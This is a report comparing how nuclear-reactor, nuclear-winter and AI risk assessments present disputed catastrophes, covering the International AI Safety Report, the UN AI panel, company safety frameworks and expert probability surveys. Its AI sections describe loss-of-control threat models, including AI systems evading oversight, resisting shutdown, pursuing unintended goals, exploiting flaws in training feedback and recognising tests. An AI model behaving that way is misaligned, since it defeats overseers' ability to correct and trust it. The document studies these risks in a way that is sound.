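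The reviewers found that the study made the risk look too high by not accounting for operators who improvise during an accident, and too low by treating common-cause failures poorly. They also doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In a television interview for *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study understated the uncertainty.

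The reviewers could not say how much wider the range should have been. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply by the contractor Science Applications that drew on work for the utilities' research institute, estimated that the study's average probability was about 12 times too high and its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The industry stood to gain from the first claim but not the second, so the second is stronger evidence.

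Critics could check the 1975 study's published calculation for omissions such as fires or common-cause failures, which was impossible with the AEC's 1957 phrase "exceedingly low". Checking it was still difficult: Lewis and colleagues found the study "inscrutable" and could seldom follow a calculation from beginning to end.

They nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish. The group advised that where data were scarce, the NRC should use the trees to work out how accidents could unfold and state the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify". This approach is close to what the IPCC now calls a storyline.

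### Withdrawing the summary

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress the commission's response. In the enclosed statement (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It also reprinted parts of its 1975 press release, in which it had told the public that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The release gave no error bars for this ratio, although the underlying estimate was uncertain.

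The commission still let its staff use the estimates to compare reactor designs or accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. It told them to send out the study only with the Lewis review, and to mention the wide uncertainty whenever they compared nuclear power with other risks.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. The study's central estimate implied a chance of about 1.5 per cent of a core melt in that time, and the top of its error range implied about 7 per cent. One accident cannot show that the estimate was wrong, but it fits the reviewers' view that the error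 range was too narrow. The accident caused no early deaths, which is what the study had predicted for most core melts.

The study's ranking of accidents held up better than its estimates of total risk. It had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of risk, and in 1978 the reviewers complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect these findings. After the Three Mile Island accident, both major investigations recommended that the NRC use the study's method more.

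### Publishing the spread

The NRC did not publish its next full assessment, *Severe Accident Risks* (usually called NUREG-1150), until 1990. It covered five plants and included estimates of uncertainty in response to the criticism of 1975. Where data were scarce, seven panels of three to ten experts supplied probability distributions.

The experts came from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. They had one to four months to analyse the questions. They then met for a discussion and gave their probabilities individually, as in the later ice-sheet workshops. But the analysts did not score them on test questions and gave everyone equal weight, citing studies in which equal weighting performed best.

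A computer then repeated the risk calculation with many combinations of values drawn from the distributions. The results appeared as bars from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with the mean and median marked. Under the chart of core damage at the five plants, the NRC advised readers to treat frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year with caution, because the analysts might have missed some kinds of accident.

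The team had two rival sets of earthquake estimates, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the utilities' research institute, and reported them separately, much as the IPCC later did with its cliff model. In an example chart, the mean chance of core damage is about 1 in 24,000 a year from failures inside the plant and, using Livermore's estimates, 1 in 5,000 a year from earthquakes. The combined chance is about 1 in 4,300 a year, close to the top of the range that the 1975 study gave for a typical reactor. Lewis and colleagues had been right to question the claim that earthquakes hardly mattered.

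However, the summary report gave no estimate of deaths from reactor accidents caused by earthquakes. A large earthquake would itself kill many people, and analysts had no agreed way to compare the two tolls. The estimates for these accidents appeared only in the contractors' technical reports, with a warning about how to read them. Wide error bars could not show a risk that the summary left out, and the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table had the same problem.

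The NRC could revise the numbers because it had published how it derived them. The first draft of NUREG-1150, in 1987, drew about 800 pages of comments. The team then changed so much that reviewers from the American Nuclear Society considered the first draft obsolete. Reviewers of the second draft recommended publishing it without extensive reanalysis.

### Nuclear winter

Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Researchers named this idea nuclear winter in 1983 and immediately disagreed about how severe it would be.

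A committee of the US National Academies reported on the atmospheric effects of nuclear war in 1985. For a 6,500-megaton war, its central estimate was 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a plausible range of 20 to 650 million, a more than thirtyfold spread. It saw a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone but gave no probability. These findings were hard to criticize as overconfident, but they were of little help to a government deciding whether to store food.

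Congress asked the National Academies to study the subject again. The mandate covered wars from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers, but only their atmospheric effects other than fallout (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identified major uncertainties and missing data at every stage between the explosions and their effects on people. It recommended that US agencies support projects in which several models run the same cases.

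The 2025 National Academies committee used four scenarios, the smallest of them a single detonation, and followed the effects from the fuel on the ground, through the fires and rising smoke, to the climate. Uncertainty compounds at each step. If five steps are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the result is uncertain by a factor of about five either way when the errors are independent, but it could be wrong by a factor of 32 when they all point in the same direction. Comparing models helps because it shows which step causes the most disagreement.

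Members of the committee also wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. *Climate Endgame* asked climate scientists for nearly the opposite. The committee members' advice makes sense if most existing studies simulate only very large fires, because planners then know little about smaller ones. But governments also need to know about the extremes, since they would cause the worst harm. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, took part in the report's release, so some readers may distrust the advice.

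CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announced an October 2026 lecture by Brian Toon, one of the scientists behind the 1983 hypothesis. It states that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth. Explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many. The estimate of zero assumes that no weapon ever explodes, so the range combines the chance of a war with its effects. The Academies' reports dealt only with the effects. The reactor studies estimated both the chance of an accident and its consequences, and multiplied them to get a single measure of risk. That made nuclear power easy to compare with other dangers, but the 1975 press release showed that such a comparison could go badly wrong.

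### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up a panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024. In committee the month before, 144 states, including China, voted for the panel, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, and the United States abstained.

*Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a panel of 21 experts whom the Secretary-General appointed to serve in a personal capacity. They will examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, and must identify what needs further research. They are due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. The UN last carried out a broad study of this kind in 1988.

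The panel met in Geneva in September 2026, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described its work as continuing in November. Unlike the 2025 committee, the panel has to cover radioactive fallout as well as smoke. Deaths from blast and fallout are much easier to calculate than deaths from failed harvests, so a single total could look more certain than it is. The panel could avoid this by giving a separate range for each cause of death at each size of war, and by putting those ranges in its summary. The NRC's 1975 summary had only comparisons and a note about factors of five.

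## How do AI risk reports present catastrophes that experts dispute?

The International AI Safety Report is AI's nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. Governments asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. It reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and software agents that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. An interim version, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out after six months' work. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Between those two editions, the team issued two shorter updates, the second of which was the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

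### Who has the last word

Government delegates negotiate the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they do not negotiate the text of Bengio's report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one representative to an advisory panel that comments on a draft. The report itself (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Like the IPCC, they make no specific policy recommendations.

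In 2024 the nominees included the chief scientific advisers of Canada and the United Kingdom, officials from the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce, and a scientist from Sony. Australia's latest nominee directs research at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the *International AI safety report 2026*. The 29 countries named in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

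Governments do not approve the text of AI risk reports, so writers can finish in months and no single government can hold up a sentence. But a minister can more easily ignore a finding they dislike. By contrast, every delegation present approved the IPCC's 2021 warning about two metres of sea-level rise.

Panel members who still disagreed with the near-final draft of the interim report could have their objections printed in it under their own names, an option the IPCC's summaries lack. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so.

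### Three versions of one warning

"Loss of control" is the catastrophe AI researchers disagree about most. In 2024 Bengio's team defined it as society being one that "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, changed this to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 chapter narrows this further to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which excludes brief escapes from supervision.

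The wording on likelihood and on current systems also changed.

| Edition | How far experts differ on the likelihood | What current systems can do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Some think it "implausible", others "likely", and others a low-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it is so severe | Broad agreement that known systems pose "no significant loss of control risk" |
| January 2025 | Opinion "varies greatly" | "Modest advancement" since May 2024 towards the abilities needed |
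| February 2026 | Opinion "varies greatly"; some think it implausible, others likely enough to "merit attention" | "Early signs" of relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable it |

The right-hand column changes steadily in one direction, while the middle column hardly changes. The one real change in the middle column is in how it describes the most worried experts. In 2024 the key points included experts who thought loss of control likely, but by 2026 the most worried group thought it only likely enough to merit attention. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 200 could belong to the second group but not the first. The reports do not give the size of any group in either year, so readers cannot tell whether expert opinion shifted or only the wording did.

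The reports became more explicit about severity and vaguer about likelihood. Since 2025, the key points have stated that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity".

No version gives a probability. In 2024 Bengio's team explained that researchers had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood, and that scientists' opinions could not replace research. This position is stricter than that of the IPCC, which since 2010 has encouraged authors to consider formal elicitation of expert judgment when evidence is thin. AI researchers had already given estimates in surveys, but the chapter did not use them.

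The missing number matters for decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule would cost 1 billion dollars and prevent a disaster costing 1 trillion. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 1,000. "Varies greatly" could describe expert estimates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, all of which would justify the rule. It could also describe estimates from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, in which case the decision depends on which experts the government believes.

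### Three conditions without odds

The 2026 edition explains more fully than earlier editions why the experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions that would all have to hold for loss of control to occur.

AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. They would also need a tendency to use those capabilities against people's intentions, because somebody directed them to or because training had given them goals their developers did not want. People would also have to deploy the systems where they had the opportunity to do so, for example with access to cloud computing, permission to spend money, or a role in running an energy grid.

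This has the same structure as the event trees in the 1975 reactor study, but without the numbers. An invented example shows how disagreement can grow when the probabilities are multiplied. If one researcher gives the three conditions chances of 50, 10 and 50 per cent, the chance of all three is 2.5 per cent, or 1 in 40. A colleague whose estimate for each condition is one-fifth as high gives 10, 2 and 10 per cent, and the chance of all three falls to 1 in 5,000. Their final estimates differ by a factor of 125.

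Multiplying like this also assumes that the conditions are independent, which the chapter gives reasons to doubt. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them, so capability and propensity may rise together. Competing companies may cut back on safeguards just as their systems become more useful. Fast progress in AI could therefore link the three conditions, much as a common-cause failure links the parts of a reactor.

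Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps fail, but Bengio and colleagues have no such records. They list what is missing: detailed models of how loss of control would unfold, estimates of uncertainty about future capabilities, and agreed thresholds at which the danger would justify mandatory safeguards. They also restrict the chapter to "active" loss of control. A separate chapter on human autonomy partly covers "passive" loss, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer steer events, but no one combines the two risks.

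### What the 2026 edition added

The second edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered, and concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues chose these risks because scientists understand them least. IPCC authors are supposed to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, whereas the whole AI report focuses on such areas. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe.

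Each section on a risk now ends with a discussion of evidence gaps and the choices policymakers face. The report also adds four OECD scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that reason well in standard ways and can do some work on a computer | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
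| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, though mostly not at physical work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD judged all four scenarios plausible but did not estimate their probabilities. Like the IPCC's storylines, each includes an account of how it could happen. The parallels are well chosen, since every pattern has occurred before with some technology. But the scenarios look equally probable because they are the same length, and readers can't tell from the chapter whether they are.

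The scenarios describe what AI might be able to do without describing the harm it might cause. Climate modellers estimate the temperature and sea level that each emissions pathway would produce, but writers on loss of control do not work out how the danger would differ if AI progress stalled or accelerated. A government that gave acceleration a one-in-five chance would still have to guess how dangerous it would be.

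The forecasts have the same limit. Several came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from people with good forecasting records. Its experts gave an even chance that AI would score 55 per cent by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030, on a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. Their median estimate was that AI would use 7.4 per cent of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also expected driverless vehicles to remain limited in 2030.

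The 2026 edition gives probabilities for how fast AI will improve, but none for whether people will lose control of it. Its forecast closest to a catastrophe comes from a pilot study in which researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8 per cent. The generalists' estimate rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Such a jump would not itself be a disaster, but it could leave less time to fix safety problems.

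Some of its projections are also less firm than they look. The key points of the chapter on future capabilities state that the computing power behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A few paragraphs later, the chapter extends the recent trend of fivefold growth a year and gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold. The gap may come from the choice of starting date, since fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five, but briefings that quote different figures will differ by a factor of about 25.

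### Forecasts that expired

By July 2026, AI systems had very probably reached the mathematics score that experts forecast for 2030. The best FrontierMath score mentioned in Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report is about 25 per cent. By July the leading score was 88 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The forecast was for undergraduate-level problems, and the UN's figure is for a harder set that runs up to research level.

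Estimates of how long AI agents can work alone have also changed. In February, the benchmark estimate was that agents could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that this length was doubling every seven months. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. Over four years, doubling every seven months would turn half an hour into about 58 hours, or a week and a half of work, while doubling every four months would turn it into about 2,050 hours, or a full working year.

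Older statements have become outdated even faster. In 2024 Bengio's team listed abilities that would raise the risk of losing control, including finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and described them all as "currently limited". The UN panel reports that in April 2026 preview models working on their own found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had survived for 27 years. On a standard test of reproducing known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year.

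A reassurance about loss of control may become outdated before the next report. Bengio and colleagues concluded from research published before December 2025 that current AI systems could not cause it, partly because agents failed at long tasks. In 1995 the IPCC similarly judged a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet improbable, mainly because it saw no sign of one, but ice sheets change slowly enough for such a judgement to hold until the next report.

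A missed forecast about mathematics is evidence about capability, the first of the three conditions. It does not show that the pessimists are right about catastrophe, because a maths score is not evidence of whether AI systems would turn their abilities against people.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act before the evidence is firm, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel has adopted the term.

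The dilemma is a version of the IPCC's choice between a false alarm and a missed warning. Naming it is useful because officials often treat waiting as neutral, but the name does not help anyone choose. In the climate case, a planner can compare the price of a barrier with a range of sea levels. AI risk reports can only describe the trade-off, for instance that keeping AI out of critical infrastructure would sacrifice benefits while letting it in might raise the risk.

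Presenting the two mistakes as a pair also makes them look similar in size. A government can repeal a clumsy regulation, though not always easily. A loss of control, as defined in 2026, would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. That is a reason to act earlier on loss of control than on, for example, AI's effect on freelance writers, where statisticians can watch the harm develop. However, a rule written for the wrong danger uses up money and political goodwill that a better rule will need.

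Waiting is also supposed to bring better evidence, as it did for ice sheets because satellites kept measuring them. For AI, the evidence may get worse in one respect. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A government that waits for clearer test results might find that the tests have become less informative.

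### The United Nations panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel first met in New York in March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and published its preliminary report four months later.

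Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council's article and previously negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues that such panels depend on a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political pressure. The UN panel gives more weight to scientists' freedom. Its members had full discretion over what to include, and no government approved the text.

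The UN panel's 40 members describe their report as a "broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point. This standard is looser than the IPCC's. It lets people from very different fields sign a document within months, but readers cannot see who disagreed with what. The General Assembly asked for a record of both scientific consensus and disagreements, but the panel records hardly any disagreement on loss of control. Its report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the risk grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act. Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report, has noted in every edition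 that some experts find the whole scenario implausible, but the panel's report does not mention this.

The phrase about guarantees is correct but gives little information about the odds. It would be true whether the risk were one in a million or one in two, and a minister reading the summary would not know which the panel had in mind.

For economic effects, by contrast, the panel gave a range of estimates. In the low estimate, AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, and in the middle one, output ends up 5 to 7 per cent higher over the same period. In the most extreme scenario, full automation raises output about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also cited a large elicitation of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, whose median forecast for US productivity growth was about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 per cent if AI advances rapidly. The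 analysis found that most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less was about how far AI would advance.

Some of this contrast is unavoidable, because economists have models and past technologies to calibrate them against. But the panel printed a range from under 1 per cent to a tenfold increase, even though a range that wide suggests the science is unsettled. It could have reported the spread of opinion on loss of control in the same way, with a warning about how little evidence supports the figures.

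The panel's list of evidence gaps makes the imbalance worse. The panel says it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions" in areas such as productivity, jobs, the environment, supply chains, the effectiveness of governance, effects on individuals and society, and the use of AI by private groups to make chemical or biological weapons, but it does not list loss of control. A reader who used the list to judge confidence would conclude that scientists understand loss of control better than they understand the labour market.

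Agreement between the two reports is weak evidence that either is right. Besides Bengio, several UN panel members, including Hoda Heidari, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, have worked on the International AI Safety Report as writers or advisers, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

### What the companies report

AI companies publish assessments of catastrophic risk too. In 2025, twelve of them issued or updated what Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. A company typically names a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses a set threshold.

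AI companies judge their models against risk thresholds and do not give a probability of disaster. During 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The IPCC used similar wording when it wrote that more than 15 metres of sea-level rise "cannot be ruled out". When the companies reach this conclusion, however, they are immediately obliged to act. Some have gone further, and the UN panel describes how, in 2026, developers limited models with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations. Giving up sales in this way is better evidence of a company's concern than the wording of its reports.

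AI companies set their own thresholds and grade their own tests, which is a weakness. According to the UN panel, these evaluations have no standard method, and nobody outside the companies verifies them. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so the public's assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies check.

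Outsiders could challenge the Reactor Safety Study's error bounds because the calculation was public. They have much less to check when a company states that a model stays below a threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have commercial reasons to keep important information private, and some of it, such as the details of a test for weapons knowledge, would be dangerous to publish.

### The IPCC's devices and the AI reports'

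The table compares how the three assessments handle a disputed catastrophe. The IPCC column refers to sea level in the 2021 report.

| Device | IPCC | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say over the summary | Governments, line by line | The writers | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Words for probability | A scale with percentages attached | Ordinary words such as "plausible", without percentages | Ordinary words such as "may" |
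| Rating of the evidence | Confidence, from very low to very high | A discussion of evidence gaps for each risk | One list of example gaps, without loss of control |
| Numbers for the disputed outcome | A low-confidence range, up to 1.6 metres by 2100 | None for loss of control | None for loss of control, several for the economy |
| Scenarios | Emissions pathways, carried through to sea level | Four paths for AI abilities, not carried through to harm | Short sketches of future technology |
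| Account of how it could happen | A storyline, from the loss of ice shelves to retreating glaciers | Three conditions, with no sequence or dates | Examples of missing safeguards |
| Use of expert judgement | Elicited ice losses, in the low-confidence projections only | Forecasts of AI abilities | Elicited forecasts of productivity |
| Time between reports | Five to seven years | About one year, with shorter updates | One year, with briefs on single topics |

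The AI reports do better in the last row, which is a considerable advantage given how quickly the FrontierMath forecast failed. They are weakest in the rows on probability and evidence. An IPCC author who writes "unlikely" commits to a figure that somebody can later check, whereas a writer who uses "plausible" commits to almost nothing.

The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside work from AI companies in its reference lists. These companies produce much of the evidence about their own products, so the asterisks let readers see how far a claim depends on them. The IPCC has had less need to mark sources this way.

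### Objections to the reports

In 2024, Seoighe objected that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". The report stated that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought its language could still suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In a note in the same volume, Bengio wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him. The 2026 edition describes AI's benefits in healthcare, science and education in a paragraph near the front, and defends its focus on risks by arguing that unmanaged risks would hold those benefits back.

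Seoighe had a point about the tone, since a document that covers only risks will read as gloomy. The objection fits the chapter on loss of control less well. Its key points in 2024 stated that current systems posed no significant risk of this kind, and listed the sceptics' view before the view of those who expected the worst. The project also included people with both outlooks. Contributors to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*.

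People who think catastrophe is likely could make the opposite complaint, and the text gives them some grounds for it, because saying that experts disagree can be a polite way to set a subject aside. The glaciologists who settled on a slow collapse in the 1980s were also reporting the part of the subject everyone could agree on. But both full editions of the report include extinction in their key points, where an IPCC-style negotiation among governments might well have removed it. The report also states that preparing for loss of control may have to start long before anyone knows how likely it is.

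Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a different criticism, objecting to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. The wording follows earlier definitions by the OECD and the European Union, but Salvaggio argues that each revision has made the people who design and train these systems less visible. He approvingly quotes a line in the body of the report that traces harm to "design and deployment decisions", but says much of the rest undermines it.

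The criticism applies especially to loss of control. A sentence about AI agents that violate instructions leaves out the company that trained them and whoever gave them access to the systems they misused. The three conditions in the International AI Safety Report partly answer this criticism, because one of them is a human decision about where to deploy AI. They also show policymakers where to intervene, since a government cannot easily change a model's tendencies but can decide whether the model may run a power station.

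The panel's independence has also come under attack. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported in September that the panel has close ties to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. Such ties could bias a panel towards either reassurance or alarm. The preliminary report strongly criticises the companies over testing and the concentration of power, which counts against a bias towards reassurance. A bias towards alarm is also possible because warnings that AI may soon escape human control advertise how powerful it is.

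Bengio's team took no input from the private sector for the 2024 interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest, but by 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and leaving them out would make the report less accurate. The writers decided which comments to accept. The IPCC publishes every review comment with the authors' reply, so anyone can check whether an interested party influenced the report.

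## What do experts say when asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe?

The AI reports give no probability for loss of control, but researchers have collected such figures from experts for several years. The most recent large set comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly puts new questions to a panel. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophes, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the answers.

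The panel has three groups: AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who are named for their accurate predictions of geopolitical events. "Expert" is used broadly here. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 were 97 researchers at think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of that period, or about 800 million people today. The experts estimated the chance of AI causing one under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts also gave an estimate that assumed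 no scenario, which appears in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. This holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than 12 times as high.

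In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before deaths could reach 800 million. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, their median for 2100 was 15 per cent, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30 per cent.

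### A much higher number from another panel

In June 2026 Saeri, Graham and colleagues published far higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a Delphi study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

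The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies did nothing new. They then estimated the chances again, assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards.

| Risk | Nothing new | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
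| Misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Misalignment is the category closest to loss of control. The Delphi panel's estimate for it, 17 per cent by 2030, is more than 50 times LEAP's 0.3 per cent, but the two panels were judging very different events. In the Delphi study, an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold. The financial threshold is lower still, even though Saeri and colleagues raised it from 10 billion dollars after a pilot because some AI-related harms exceed 10 billion dollars every year.

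LEAP also asked about a smaller event, which allows a fairer comparison. Its experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35. The experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying each group's two answers gives a chance of about 15 per cent by 2031 for the experts and 17 for the superforecasters, close to the Delphi percentages. The match is rough, since 50 deaths is a lower threshold than a million and the Delphi experts judged one kind of risk at a time, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the definitions.

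Some of the remaining difference is because LEAP published medians, while Saeri and colleagues averaged the panel's answers. If nine experts say 1 per cent and the tenth says 50 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the average is 5.9 per cent. This choice matters most where experts disagree most, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed most sharply over how much probability to give the catastrophic level.

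Saeri and colleagues report an average of 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, not the range of expert opinion. With four times as many experts and the same mixture of views, the interval would be about half as wide, but the experts would disagree just as much.

The probabilities of the 18 risks cannot be combined into one figure either, because the categories overlap heavily. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the university's press release, warns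 against combining the figures. The experts' answers imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.5 per cent or more, since that is the highest figure for any single risk.

The warning about thresholds was easier to miss. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The 100-billion-dollar threshold appears a few paragraphs later. Someone who reads only the first sentence will mistake a figure that includes costly computer crime for a forecast of mass death, much as readers of the IPCC's 2007 table took the 59-centimetre figure without the qualification in its column header.

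### Earlier surveys and what became of them

The Forecasting Research Institute first collected forecasts on this scale in a tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in the various threats to humanity. The tournament used the same definition of a catastrophe as LEAP. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13 per cent, and the specialists' was 12 per cent.

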